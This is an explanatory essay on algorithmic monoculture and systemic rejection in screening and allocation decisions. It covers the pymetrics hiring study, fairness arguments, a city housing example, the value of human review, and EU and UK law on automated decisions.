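A manager who turns people down for an arbitrary reason keeps each of them out of one job. If every employer uses software that applies the same arbitrary reason, those people may not find work at all. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that exclusion on this scale is unfair even if the software is accurate overall. The writer Cathy O'Neil describes Kyle Behm, a job seeker who was turned down by one firm after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. His case is an example of *systemic rejection*, in which every decision-maker a person applies to turns that person down.

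In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) object to monoculture even when the shared model can be justified. They build on Joseph Fishkin's theory of *bottlenecks*, the narrow places people have to pass through to reach opportunities. Fishkin discusses an imaginary society in which warriors get everything worth having, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if the contest were fair and every child had the same training from birth, a child who would make an excellent scribe but throws the javelin badly would have no way to succeed.

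A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities and controls access more strictly. The city's housing list controls access strictly, because nobody gets a social home without going through it. It affects fewer opportunities than the warriors' contest, since people can also rent privately, though that option does little to help Amina.

Jain and colleagues then ask whether pluralism requires employers to differ in their models, criteria or procedures, or requires more employers. They conclude that none of this matters unless people with different characteristics get a variety of chances. Ten employers with ten models don't help if all ten shortlist the same people. One rule could also be enough, as in the rich society they imagine, where a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and leaves out a different 1% each year.

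Monoculture can also be bad for employers, as Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, by a factor of 0.5 for a recruiter and 0.46 for the algorithm. On average, a firm then gets a candidate worth:

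| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 6.18, whereas each would get 6.21 if both relied on their recruiters. The second firm to hire would learn more from a fresh opinion than from a ranking whose top candidate has already been hired.

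The loss in this example is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on how large it can get. However many firms and methods there are, the best achievable total value of the people hired is at most twice the total in the worst stable outcome, where no firm can gain by changing its method alone. The ratio between these two totals is called the *price of anarchy*.

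The proof compares a stable outcome with the best possible plan. In the stable outcome, some of the people a firm would hire under the plan have already been hired by firms that move earlier. The others are still available when their firm's turn comes, so that firm could get at least their value, on average, by switching to the method it uses in the plan. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' current hires must be worth at least as much as these people. One of the two groups accounts for at least half of the plan's value, so the stable outcome is worth at least half as much as the plan.

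The limit of 2 holds only if every method is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If bias makes the right order only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to about 2.6. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow with the number of firms. All these figures measure the value of the hires to employers, so they don't show how the people left out are affected.

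### The records of 3.4 million applicants

Until recently, most of the evidence on systemic rejection was theoretical. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover 3,372,132 people who made 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

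Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, planning and willingness to take risks. The company trains a model for each client to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. If an applicant scores below 0.5, the model doesn't recommend them, and a human is unlikely to consider them further. About 42% of applications for an average position fell below that score.

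Most employers didn't share a model, though 42 models served more than one company. But twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so two employers with different models could be judging that person on the same few hours of play.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. To find out how often this would happen by chance, Bommasani and colleagues calculated a *baseline of independence*. If one person applies to three firms, the baseline is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all fail. For firms that reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants, it is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%.

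As a rough guide, if every position rejected 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02% of those who applied for ten. The researchers calculated their baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate of systemic rejection was above it for every number of applications. The 4% figure for ten applications represents only about 20 people, since 84% of applicants applied for just one position and only 522 applied for exactly ten. The evidence is much stronger for smaller numbers of applications, where each group contains thousands of people.

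For comparison, the researchers turned to an earlier study by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and main characteristics as coming from one person. This time independence predicted the results well:

| Applications per invented person | Predicted share with no reply from any employer | Observed share |
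|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

After ten applications, applicants in this study were about as likely to have failed everywhere as those screened by pymetrics. But the employers here contacted only about a quarter of applicants, while pymetrics recommended more than half and still rejected some people repeatedly.

Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether those people could have succeeded by applying elsewhere. They had pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models and got results for 939 of them. Even the least successful of them got recommendations from 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated people who applied only for positions that shared applicants with the ones they had really chosen. These people needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection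 below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Having many models also made discrimination harder to see. American regulators may investigate if an employer selects a group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, no racial group's selection rate fell below that threshold. But among positions with enough data, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to positions that failed it for their group, and Asian applicants sent 15%.

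### Similar software or weaker applicants?

The baseline accounts for how selective each position is, but not for how strong each applicant is. Suppose half of all applicants are weak, and each employer independently rejects 70% of the weak applicants and 14% of the strong ones, for an average of 42%. About 12% of people who apply to four employers would then be rejected by all four, compared with a baseline of 3%, even though the employers share no software.

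The comparison study can't rule this out, because Kline and his colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Their study clearly shows that the same people kept failing, but it is less clear how much of this was due to the shared vendor.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same difficulty in research on whether language models agree too much. If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and are independent on every question, they will both be right or both be wrong 58% of the time. But if each model gets 95% right on an easy half of the questions and 45% right on a hard half, that figure rises to about 70%, even though neither model influences the other.

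The researchers reanalysed two collections of test results, covering 72 and 451 language models. Accounting for question difficulty greatly reduced the apparent excess agreement and sometimes made it slightly negative.

That correction can also go too far. Researchers infer how difficult a question is from how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues found no unusual agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared once they added models from other companies. This means that monoculture becomes harder to detect as more of the models being compared share it. Some clusters among the 451 models matched their developers, which the researchers take as evidence of real monoculture.

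They recommend that researchers justify what level of agreement they consider normal and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable assumptions. The hiring data need this check. But if the games are the only evidence of an applicant's strength, the correction will treat the games' mistakes as the applicant's weakness. A better test would be to have several unrelated companies screen the same people, then track how those people perform at work.

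### Being considered and being hired

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual complaint about exclusion is mistaken. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model of the two firms, so he does see problems with monoculture. Their main point is that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. Even when two firms share a ranking, the runner-up at the first can still be hired by the second, because the first has already hired the top candidate.

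In one example, three candidates, A, B and C, apply to two firms that hire one person each. If both firms use the same randomly chosen ranking, C misses out only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings, or one in three. If each firm has its own random ranking, C misses out when the first firm prefers somebody else and the second prefers the remaining rival. The chance of this is ⅔ × ½, also one in three. The same is true of A and B.

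Hedden and Raghavan accept that several rules would get more people hired if every firm took everyone above a fixed score. But that would require extra jobs, and they see no reason to expect that using several rules would create them.

Screening works much more like the fixed-score case, because recommending one applicant need not prevent a model from recommending another. Suppose 100 people apply to three employers, each of which shortlists half of them and hires ten:

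| | One shared rule | Three independent rules |
|---|---|---|
| People on at least one shortlist | 50 | about 88 |
| People on no shortlist | 50 | about 12 |
| People hired | 30 | 30 |

The two papers can therefore both be right. Bommasani and colleagues measured recommendations, and a shared vendor can greatly increase the number of people whom no human considers. Hedden and Raghavan are concerned with who ends up with a job, and 70 people out of 100 may go without one whether or not employers share a vendor, though they may not be the same 70. The hiring data don't show whom employers eventually hired, so they can't refute the argument about jobs.

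There is a separate dispute about how much it matters to be considered. Creel thinks that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant gains little from being shortlisted if she still doesn't get the job, although an interview may give her practice or confidence. Their reply seems right if the recruiter would also have turned her down, but it is less convincing if the software screened her out by mistake, because reaching a human may be her only chance to have the mistake corrected.

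The argument also depends on how fixed the supply is. With 100 flats to allocate, three rules would house no more people than one rule. Hedden and Raghavan think lending is similar because lenders have limited funds, but credit is less strictly limited than housing, so several rules might well get more borrowers approved. Film awards are at the other extreme, because every jury can choose the same actor. If the juries shared a ranking, more actors would go without a prize.

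### Chances, effort and information

Polyculture might give more applicants a chance of getting a job, even if the same number are hired. John Broome argues that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with somewhat weaker claims should still have some chance. Under monoculture, an applicant may have no chance once the shared model has ranked them.

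Hedden and Raghavan point out that polyculture has the same effect if every model is deterministic and firms hire in a set order. They also doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates a chance. Even if it does, uncertain outcomes are not always fairer. If two people should have 90% and 10% chances of getting a job, giving it to the stronger candidate comes closer to that than tossing a coin.

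A more worrying possibility is that monoculture leaves the same people out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan show that polyculture can do this too. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B misses out twice despite never coming last. The example doesn't show that persistent exclusion is as common under polyculture as under monoculture. In the pymetrics case, one bad session could count against a person at every client for nearly a year, whereas a company with its own test would have assessed them afresh.

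Monoculture may also give people too little control over their prospects. Someone who does badly in one application can usually prepare better for the next, but this doesn't help if the next firm receives the same score. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good model would respond to new qualifications and recent work. They add that polyculture rewards people for sending more applications, which favours those with time and money. But a single test gives everyone one target to train for, so people may get better at the test without getting better at the job. A rule that averages several different tests would make this harder to do.

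Hedden and Raghavan find the arguments about information more persuasive. Several independent judgements contain more information than one, because their errors differ. Under polyculture, firms can also discover talent that a shared model would overlook. If everyone relies on the same estimates, a candidate who is unlucky early may never get another chance to prove the estimate wrong. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms with independent information hired better people over time than firms that shared one equally good source.

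A single rule that combines many judgements, called an *ensemble*, can provide most of these benefits. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ensemble produced the best hires, closely followed by polyculture, with an ordinary shared model further behind. Every hire under the ensemble drew on all the available information, whereas each firm under polyculture used only its own. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that an ensemble may be impractical. To reproduce the judgement of every hiring manager, a company would first have to collect those judgements.

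### Different errors and different values

An ensemble works by averaging out errors, which makes sense only if all the judgements are about the same thing. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, each candidate has one true value, and the firms differ only in how they misjudge it.

The city could use an ensemble in this way to estimate need. If three models predict how likely Amina is to lose her place in the shelter, their average will probably be more accurate than any one prediction. But if one model ranks people by need, another by waiting time and a third by local ties, their rankings differ because they reflect different values, not because of error. Averaging them produces a compromise between those values, which is another aggregation rule that residents can dispute.

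Using several models trained towards one idea of merit also doesn't make a city pluralistic. With three imperfect models of need, Bruno might occasionally be housed because one of them overestimates how bad his flat is, but never because he has waited nine years. Using several models this way adds noise to the decision without giving any weight to the value he cares about.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how far such models can at least avoid making the same mistakes. If three models learn from separate datasets and each has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular person, all three will misjudge that person only 0.8% of the time. Companies often have just one dataset, though. Cohen and colleagues show that training several models on the same data can still help if the errors come from random choices in training, but not if the data are unrepresentative.

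One example is a small group of qualified people who make up 1% of the population. A random dataset of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, every model trained on it may reject the whole group, however many models there are. With 500 people, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Collecting more data is the only general remedy for this kind of failure, and it makes the models better at finding qualified people without changing what counts as qualified.

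The distinction also matters for algorithmic pluralism. Jain and colleagues value different criteria only as a way to give different people opportunities, so for them, helpful randomness can be as good as a difference in values. That is a reasonable answer to Kyle Behm, who wanted a chance of a job, but a poor one to Bruno, who thinks the city is wrong about what it owes people and would still think so if a lucky error got him a flat.

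### Rules set by each community

If people disagree about values, different communities could set different rules. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) start from their earlier view that societies can hold together despite lasting disagreement. They compare society to a patchwork quilt of different communities. One community may think it fair to share things equally, another to give most to those in need, and another to reward effort. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to follow the norms of their setting, adapt as those norms change, and let communities customise them. They also want *polycentric governance*, in which several centres of authority share control.

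Using several decision rules can reduce the number of people who live under a rule they oppose. Suppose a city has two districts with 500 residents each. In the north, 400 people want to prioritise need and 100 want to prioritise local ties. In the south, 150 want to prioritise need and 350 local ties. A single citywide vote would prioritise need, against the wishes of 450 people. If each district decided for itself, only 250 people would be outvoted.

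The proposal suits chatbots especially well. Leibo and colleagues had earlier pointed out that people expect different behaviour from a technical support forum and a comedy forum, although both may use the same model. Someone who dislikes the jokes on one forum can join another, and the jokes mostly affect people who chose to be there.

Housing is harder because the rule also affects people who had no part in making it. If every district gives priority to its own long-term residents, Amina will come last in all of them. Even if each district held a fair vote and chose its own weights, the result is still systemic rejection. As with ten employers who shortlist the same people, having many decision-makers does not protect a newcomer if they all count the same thing against her.

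Local control can also strengthen a local majority. The 150 people in the south who put need first were on the winning side in the citywide vote, but they now live under their neighbours' rule. They may be unable to afford to move north. A minority spread thinly across every district may never win anywhere.

Leibo and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that groups' norms often affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They also say that a society can be stable because people accept its procedures as legitimate, because the state coerces them, or because powerful people benefit. A local arrangement's survival is therefore weak evidence that the people under it accept it.

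Leibo and colleagues give the American federal government's enforcement of school desegregation as an example of coercion. Most people would now say it was right to overrule local norms in that case. Local rules therefore need outer limits, and a wider authority has to set them. French state officials already set such limits on points for local ties. Leibo and colleagues accept such limits as practical ways to protect coexistence, not as timeless truths. But communities that reject a limit will still question the wider authority's right to impose it, so decentralisation moves the dispute about legitimacy to a higher level without ending it.

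### Leaving some decisions to chance

As a remedy for systemic rejection, Creel proposes that each firm add some randomness to its screening, which might be cheaper than developing many different models. Suppose ten employers share a model, but each gives the applicants it would reject a 20% chance of being reviewed by a human anyway. Someone the model would reject who applies to all ten then has an 89% chance of at least one human review. This requires each employer to make its own random draw. If a vendor drew once and stored the result, as pymetrics stored people's game results, the applicants who lost that draw would be rejected by all ten employers.

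Reading applications that the model rates as weak takes employers some time, but it lets them find out whether the model was right about those people. Without that information, a model's mistakes about the people it rejects can go unnoticed for years.

Using chance to allocate the good itself is more controversial. Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson draw on Broome's theory to argue that decisions about scarce resources should be partly random if they rely on machine learning. Broome suggests making each person's chance proportional to the strength of their claim. If the city did this with the scores from the model in which need counts double, Amina would have a 38% chance of the flat, Bruno 32% and Clara 30%. These chances are nearly equal, although the city has decided that Amina's claim is clearly the strongest. Hedden and Raghavan object that when claims differ in strength, fairness may require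 giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim.

A lottery is easier to defend when the scores are too close to mean much. In the earlier case, Bruno and Clara tied, and then Bruno waited another month. Officials could treat the tiny difference this made as a tie and draw lots. The city would have to set the margin for a tie in advance, and somebody just outside it would have a complaint. The city could also draw lots between whole rules, as in a random dictatorship, so that each value sometimes prevails.

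Randomness reduces the harm when a model repeatedly makes the same mistake about somebody, and it can settle a choice when officials have no good reason to prefer one person. It is much less suitable when they do have one. The city could show Bruno and Clara that their claims were equal and let them watch the draw. It would have far more trouble explaining to Amina, who is still in a shelter with her son, that a draw had given the flat to somebody who needed it less.

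## What is owed to a person whom the general rule fits badly?

A lottery can settle a tie, but it doesn't help someone when the rule leaves out their most important circumstance. Suppose the city has decided that need counts double. Bruno's current flat is up four flights of stairs, and his knee is now so bad that he sometimes stays indoors for days. The application form asks about overcrowding and rent but not about stairs, so the model still gives him 4 out of 10 for need. His overall score is 5.0, and Amina comes first with 6.0. If an official who knew about the stairs rated his need at 7, his overall score would be 6.5 and he would get the new flat.

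Bruno might say that the city hasn't treated him as an individual. That complaint is hard to interpret if, as Schauer argued, even a detailed assessment relies on comparing people with others. An official who moved Bruno up the list would also be judging him as a member of a group, people with bad knees. Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower requirement than a ban on generalising.

### Treating people as individuals

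Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that we treat someone as an individual if and only if our treatment takes account of "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" to us (quoted in Munch and Knudsen, *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*). By this definition, the city may use statistics, but if Bruno's doctor has written to the housing office about the stairs, someone has to read the letter and take it into account.

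The answer is less clear if nobody has told the office about the person's circumstances. The information reasonably available to the city depends partly on what it asks, so a city could reduce its duties by asking fewer questions on its form. The account works better if it also covers facts that the city could easily have learned.

Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a particular way of wronging people into a general duty to be careful with evidence. He thinks treating people as individuals means treating them as autonomous people who decide for themselves how to act. Munch and Knudsen describe an admissions officer who discards Muhammad's college application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. The officer ignores that Muhammad decides how he behaves. On Eidelson's account, a model would wrong Bruno in a similar way if it predicted that he would be a bad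 tenant because other men his age had fallen behind with the rent. The account has little bearing on Bruno's knee, which is not something he decided.

Munch and Knudsen object that wrongly locking somebody up disregards their autonomy but not obviously their individuality. They want us to notice people's *agency*, including what people do together as a group. If all the tenants in Bruno's building had withheld rent in protest at the damp, a model that recorded his arrears as personal unreliability would be wrong about him because it ignored the group. But this account also concerns what people do, so it doesn't help with the stairs either.

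Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, rejects a right to personalised decisions. Statistical tools can tailor a sentence very closely to an offender and still leave him worse off. She instead interprets the right as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the law, so officials must be able to justify their procedures to each person and not only on average. On her account, officials may use a factor to predict crime only if people can control it and know that officials use it. The benefits to the people it burdens must also outweigh any burden they can't avoid.

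Some risk scores in criminal justice clearly fail these tests. Dancy (2026) writes in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* that parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can raise an offender's score, and that developers and users of such tools do not widely publicise these factors.

Jorgensen designed her conditions for criminal law, and the one about control doesn't apply to housing. A court shouldn't punish Bruno for something he can't control, but a housing office should help him partly because he can't control his knee. The demand for a justification addressed to each person still applies. The city can tell Bruno that a short form saves everybody time, but that is a weak reason for leaving him stuck indoors if one more question would have revealed the problem.

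Jorgensen also discusses an idea that applies even more directly, which is that an official needs *resilient* confidence before harming somebody on the basis of a prediction. Confidence is resilient if new information is unlikely to overturn it. The city's confidence that Amina has the stronger claim isn't resilient, because a single fact about stairs overturns it.

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve *individual justice*, the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. This account suits Bruno best. As *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, people can give an automated system only the evidence its fields allow, whereas a caseworker can hear about the stairs and see that they matter to the purpose of the rule.

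The caseworker still generalises, but she can recognise a relevant fact that nobody anticipated. That advantage has shrunk because a language model can also read Bruno's letter and flag the stairs, but somebody still has to decide how much the stairs should count.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before harming someone on the basis of the rule, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the possible harm is greater. They draw partly on American sentencing law. In 1976, the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record.

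A person can be an exception because the model learned from too few people like them, is too simple to capture their situation, or was developed in a different place. Bruno is an exception because of *partial observability*, meaning that the model has no information that distinguishes him from people in similar flats who climb the stairs easily.

Cen and Raghavan would require the city to address three matters before it applied the model:

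1. **Harm.** The city evaluates how much damage each possible outcome could do. If little is at stake, a cursory check is enough.
2. **Individualisation.** It justifies the rule by how much relevant information about each person the rule uses.
3. **Uncertainty.** It shows that the decision takes proper account of what the model can't know, or that the model communicates this clearly to the official who decides.

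More individualisation is not always better, because a more personal comparison uses less evidence. Suppose a model compares each applicant with past applicants who gave the same answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and each question halves the group that still matches. Out of 10,000 past applicants, only about ten will match a new applicant on ten questions, and about one will match on thirteen.

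More information also can't remove uncertainty about things that haven't happened yet. In an extreme example, a decision-maker must decide whether to confine a newborn for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will commit murder. Even a prediction that used every fact available at birth could not justify confining the child.

The right differs from a right to a correct decision. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate it even when the sentence happened to be right, while a careful decision-maker can make a mistake without violating it. The right therefore helps people who can never prove that a decision was wrong. A defendant denied bail, for example, cannot show that he would have turned up for his trial.

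Anyone who thought a decision-maker had neglected any of the three matters could challenge the decision. The decision-maker could answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed other people disproportionately. The challenger could then win by describing a better procedure that would have avoided both problems.

Cen and Raghavan's proposal would shift much of the burden of proof. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly on the grounds that he could have denied or explained the information about him that went into the score. Under the proposal, the state would have had to show that the score was suitable for his case.

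Cen and Raghavan's proposal fits detention better than housing. They think a decision-maker who is too uncertain should choose the less harmful option, which a judge can do by releasing the defendant. The city has no harmless option, because if Bruno gets the flat, Amina and her son stay in the shelter. Bruno would therefore have a right to have the stairs considered, but that would not entitle him to the flat.

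### Do exceptions favour the articulate?

An automatic speeding fine treats all drivers alike, including one rushing to hospital to see a sick relative. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this example to show what strict impartiality leaves out, but the chapter warns against officials who set automated decisions aside to favour unemployed family members. Binns notes that uneven use of human judgement can also create inequities.

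Even honest officials will mostly help the people who ask. Suppose 1,000 applicants deserve an exception because the form misses something decisive about them, and half of them are confident with paperwork. If 40% of the confident applicants and 10% of the others ask for a review, and officials grant half the requests from each group, then 100 confident applicants and 25 others will get exceptions, which gives the confident half four-fifths of the total.

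One reply is that strict rules don't get rid of discretion. As Cen and Raghavan recount, mandatory sentences in the United States shifted power from judges and juries to prosecutors, who could bring excessive charges to obtain easy guilty pleas and worked largely in secret. Some juries refused to convict murderers because the death penalty would have followed automatically. A rule without exceptions also favours people whose circumstances happen to fit it.

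The city can also make exceptions fairer. It could ask every applicant whether the form has missed anything important, pay somebody to help people answer, and make officials record a reason for each exception. The reason would have to hold for anyone in the same position. If stairs justify moving Bruno up the list, they justify it for everybody with a similar knee problem, and the city should add a question about stairs to the form.

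This also gives Amina an answer if she asks why the rule did not apply to both of them. The revised rule does apply to both, and his claim is stronger under it. She may still think it unfair that the city changed the rule just before her turn, which is a good reason to look for missing questions before a flat becomes available.

An alternative is to send a human the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. That would reach people who never complain, but it might miss Bruno. The model has no data about his knee, so its confidence in his case may be quite high.

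### Does human review correct automated decisions?

All this assumes that officials will correct a rule's mistakes when they can, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Poland, software introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the category, but official figures showed they did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Critics attributed the low rate to a lack of time and staff's fear of their supervisors, though the software might have been right nearly every time.

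In a more encouraging 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of decisions by staff who answered calls about possible neglect or abuse at an American child welfare office. The staff saw a risk score and then decided whether to investigate. If they had followed the score alone, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%. Their actual decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, they said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the score's limitations. The smaller gap shows that they did more than approve the software's output, though it doesn't prove that their individual decisions were better.

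Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. None found that people followed a prediction more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whatever its source. That supports the worry that human review brings back bias. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this effect, but it came soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, which may have made them more cautious.

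A reviewer who has only the facts the model used may not add much. Jorgensen reports that COMPAS, the American risk score, used up to 137 facts about a defendant and was right about 68% of the time. Untrained people who knew only seven facts did at least as well, though predictions of this kind have tended to level off at 65% to 70%. The child welfare staff, by contrast, had information from the calls themselves. Review is probably most useful when officials can learn something the model doesn't know and have the time and authority to act on it. An appeal can give them that information, but only if someone files one.

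### What European law provides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

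Article 22 could have been easy to avoid, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice considered a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The company argued that it only produced scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. If the city's housing officers nearly always follow the model's ranking, the ranking probably counts as a decision too, and the city needs a law that authorises it and protects applicants.

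In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interests against hers.

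An explanation of that kind could show Bruno that the model has no information about stairs. But it might cover only the facts the model does use, for example "with two more people in your flat, you would have come first".

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin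 once the European Parliament settles its own position. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human took part. Under Article 86, people can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for essential public services, and the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance as one of these services. If officials wrote a points table and a computer only adds up the points, the system is probably not an AI system under the Act.

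Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is less certain, because the Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The proposal would not change Article 86 itself. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the Council confirmed a compromise on the wider package in May. A city might argue that nobody can demand an explanation of a high-risk system until the classification rules apply, and an applicant could answer that Article 86 has its own date.

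### Britain's 2025 reform

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes to data protection took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions that are solely automated, meaning that no human had a meaningful part in them, as long as they provide safeguards. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

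The older restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A British city could therefore automate a ranking based on rent and waiting time more freely than a French one. If the British city added a question about knees, the older restrictions would apply to decisions that used the answers. This protects medical privacy, but it may discourage cities from asking the question that would have helped Bruno.

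Both systems let a person who has already lost ask for a human to step in. They differ more for people who never complain, because EU law allows an organisation to automate the decision only on one of a few grounds. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that the European law reveals a misconception about how human judgement works alongside automated systems. The Polish figures support that doubt, which also applies to the British safeguards.

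### Can people challenge the values in a rule?

Bruno could have three quite different complaints about the same result:

| Complaint | What would put it right | Do these laws help? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk entered four years of waiting instead of nine | Correcting the entry | Yes, he can have the data corrected and contest the result |
| The form leaves out the stairs | Considering a fact outside the rule | Partly, since he can tell a human about them, but the human need not change the result |
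| Waiting should count more than need | Changing the weights | Hardly at all |

*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* notes that people use the principle of treating like cases alike to question both how officials apply a rule and what the rule contains. The laws above deal mainly with how officials apply it. They let Bruno contest "the decision", but a reviewer can reject his complaint without considering whether the weights are right if she finds that the city applied its published weights to accurate facts. An explanation might tell him how much waiting counts and help him argue in public for a change, but it gives him no power to change the weights.

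The right to be an exception wouldn't give him that power either. The city could record everybody's stairs, account carefully for uncertainty and still count need double. The rule would then fit Bruno's circumstances, so he would have no claim to be an exception, even though he disagreed with it.

Courts sometimes hear challenges to what a rule contains. Loomis also objected that his risk score took account of his sex. The Wisconsin court answered that using sex made the score more accurate and so served a non-discriminatory purpose. Discrimination law can exclude some factors from a rule, and judges can strike down a rule that a public body had no power to make. But a housing office may lawfully consider need, waiting time and local ties, so a court would probably let the council decide how to weigh them.

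Article 35 of the GDPR comes closest to giving people a say on the rule itself. It requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance and, "where appropriate", to seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. The city could use this assessment to ask applicants about its weights before switching the model on, but it would not have to follow their advice. To get waiting time counted double, Bruno would still have to persuade the council or help to vote it out.
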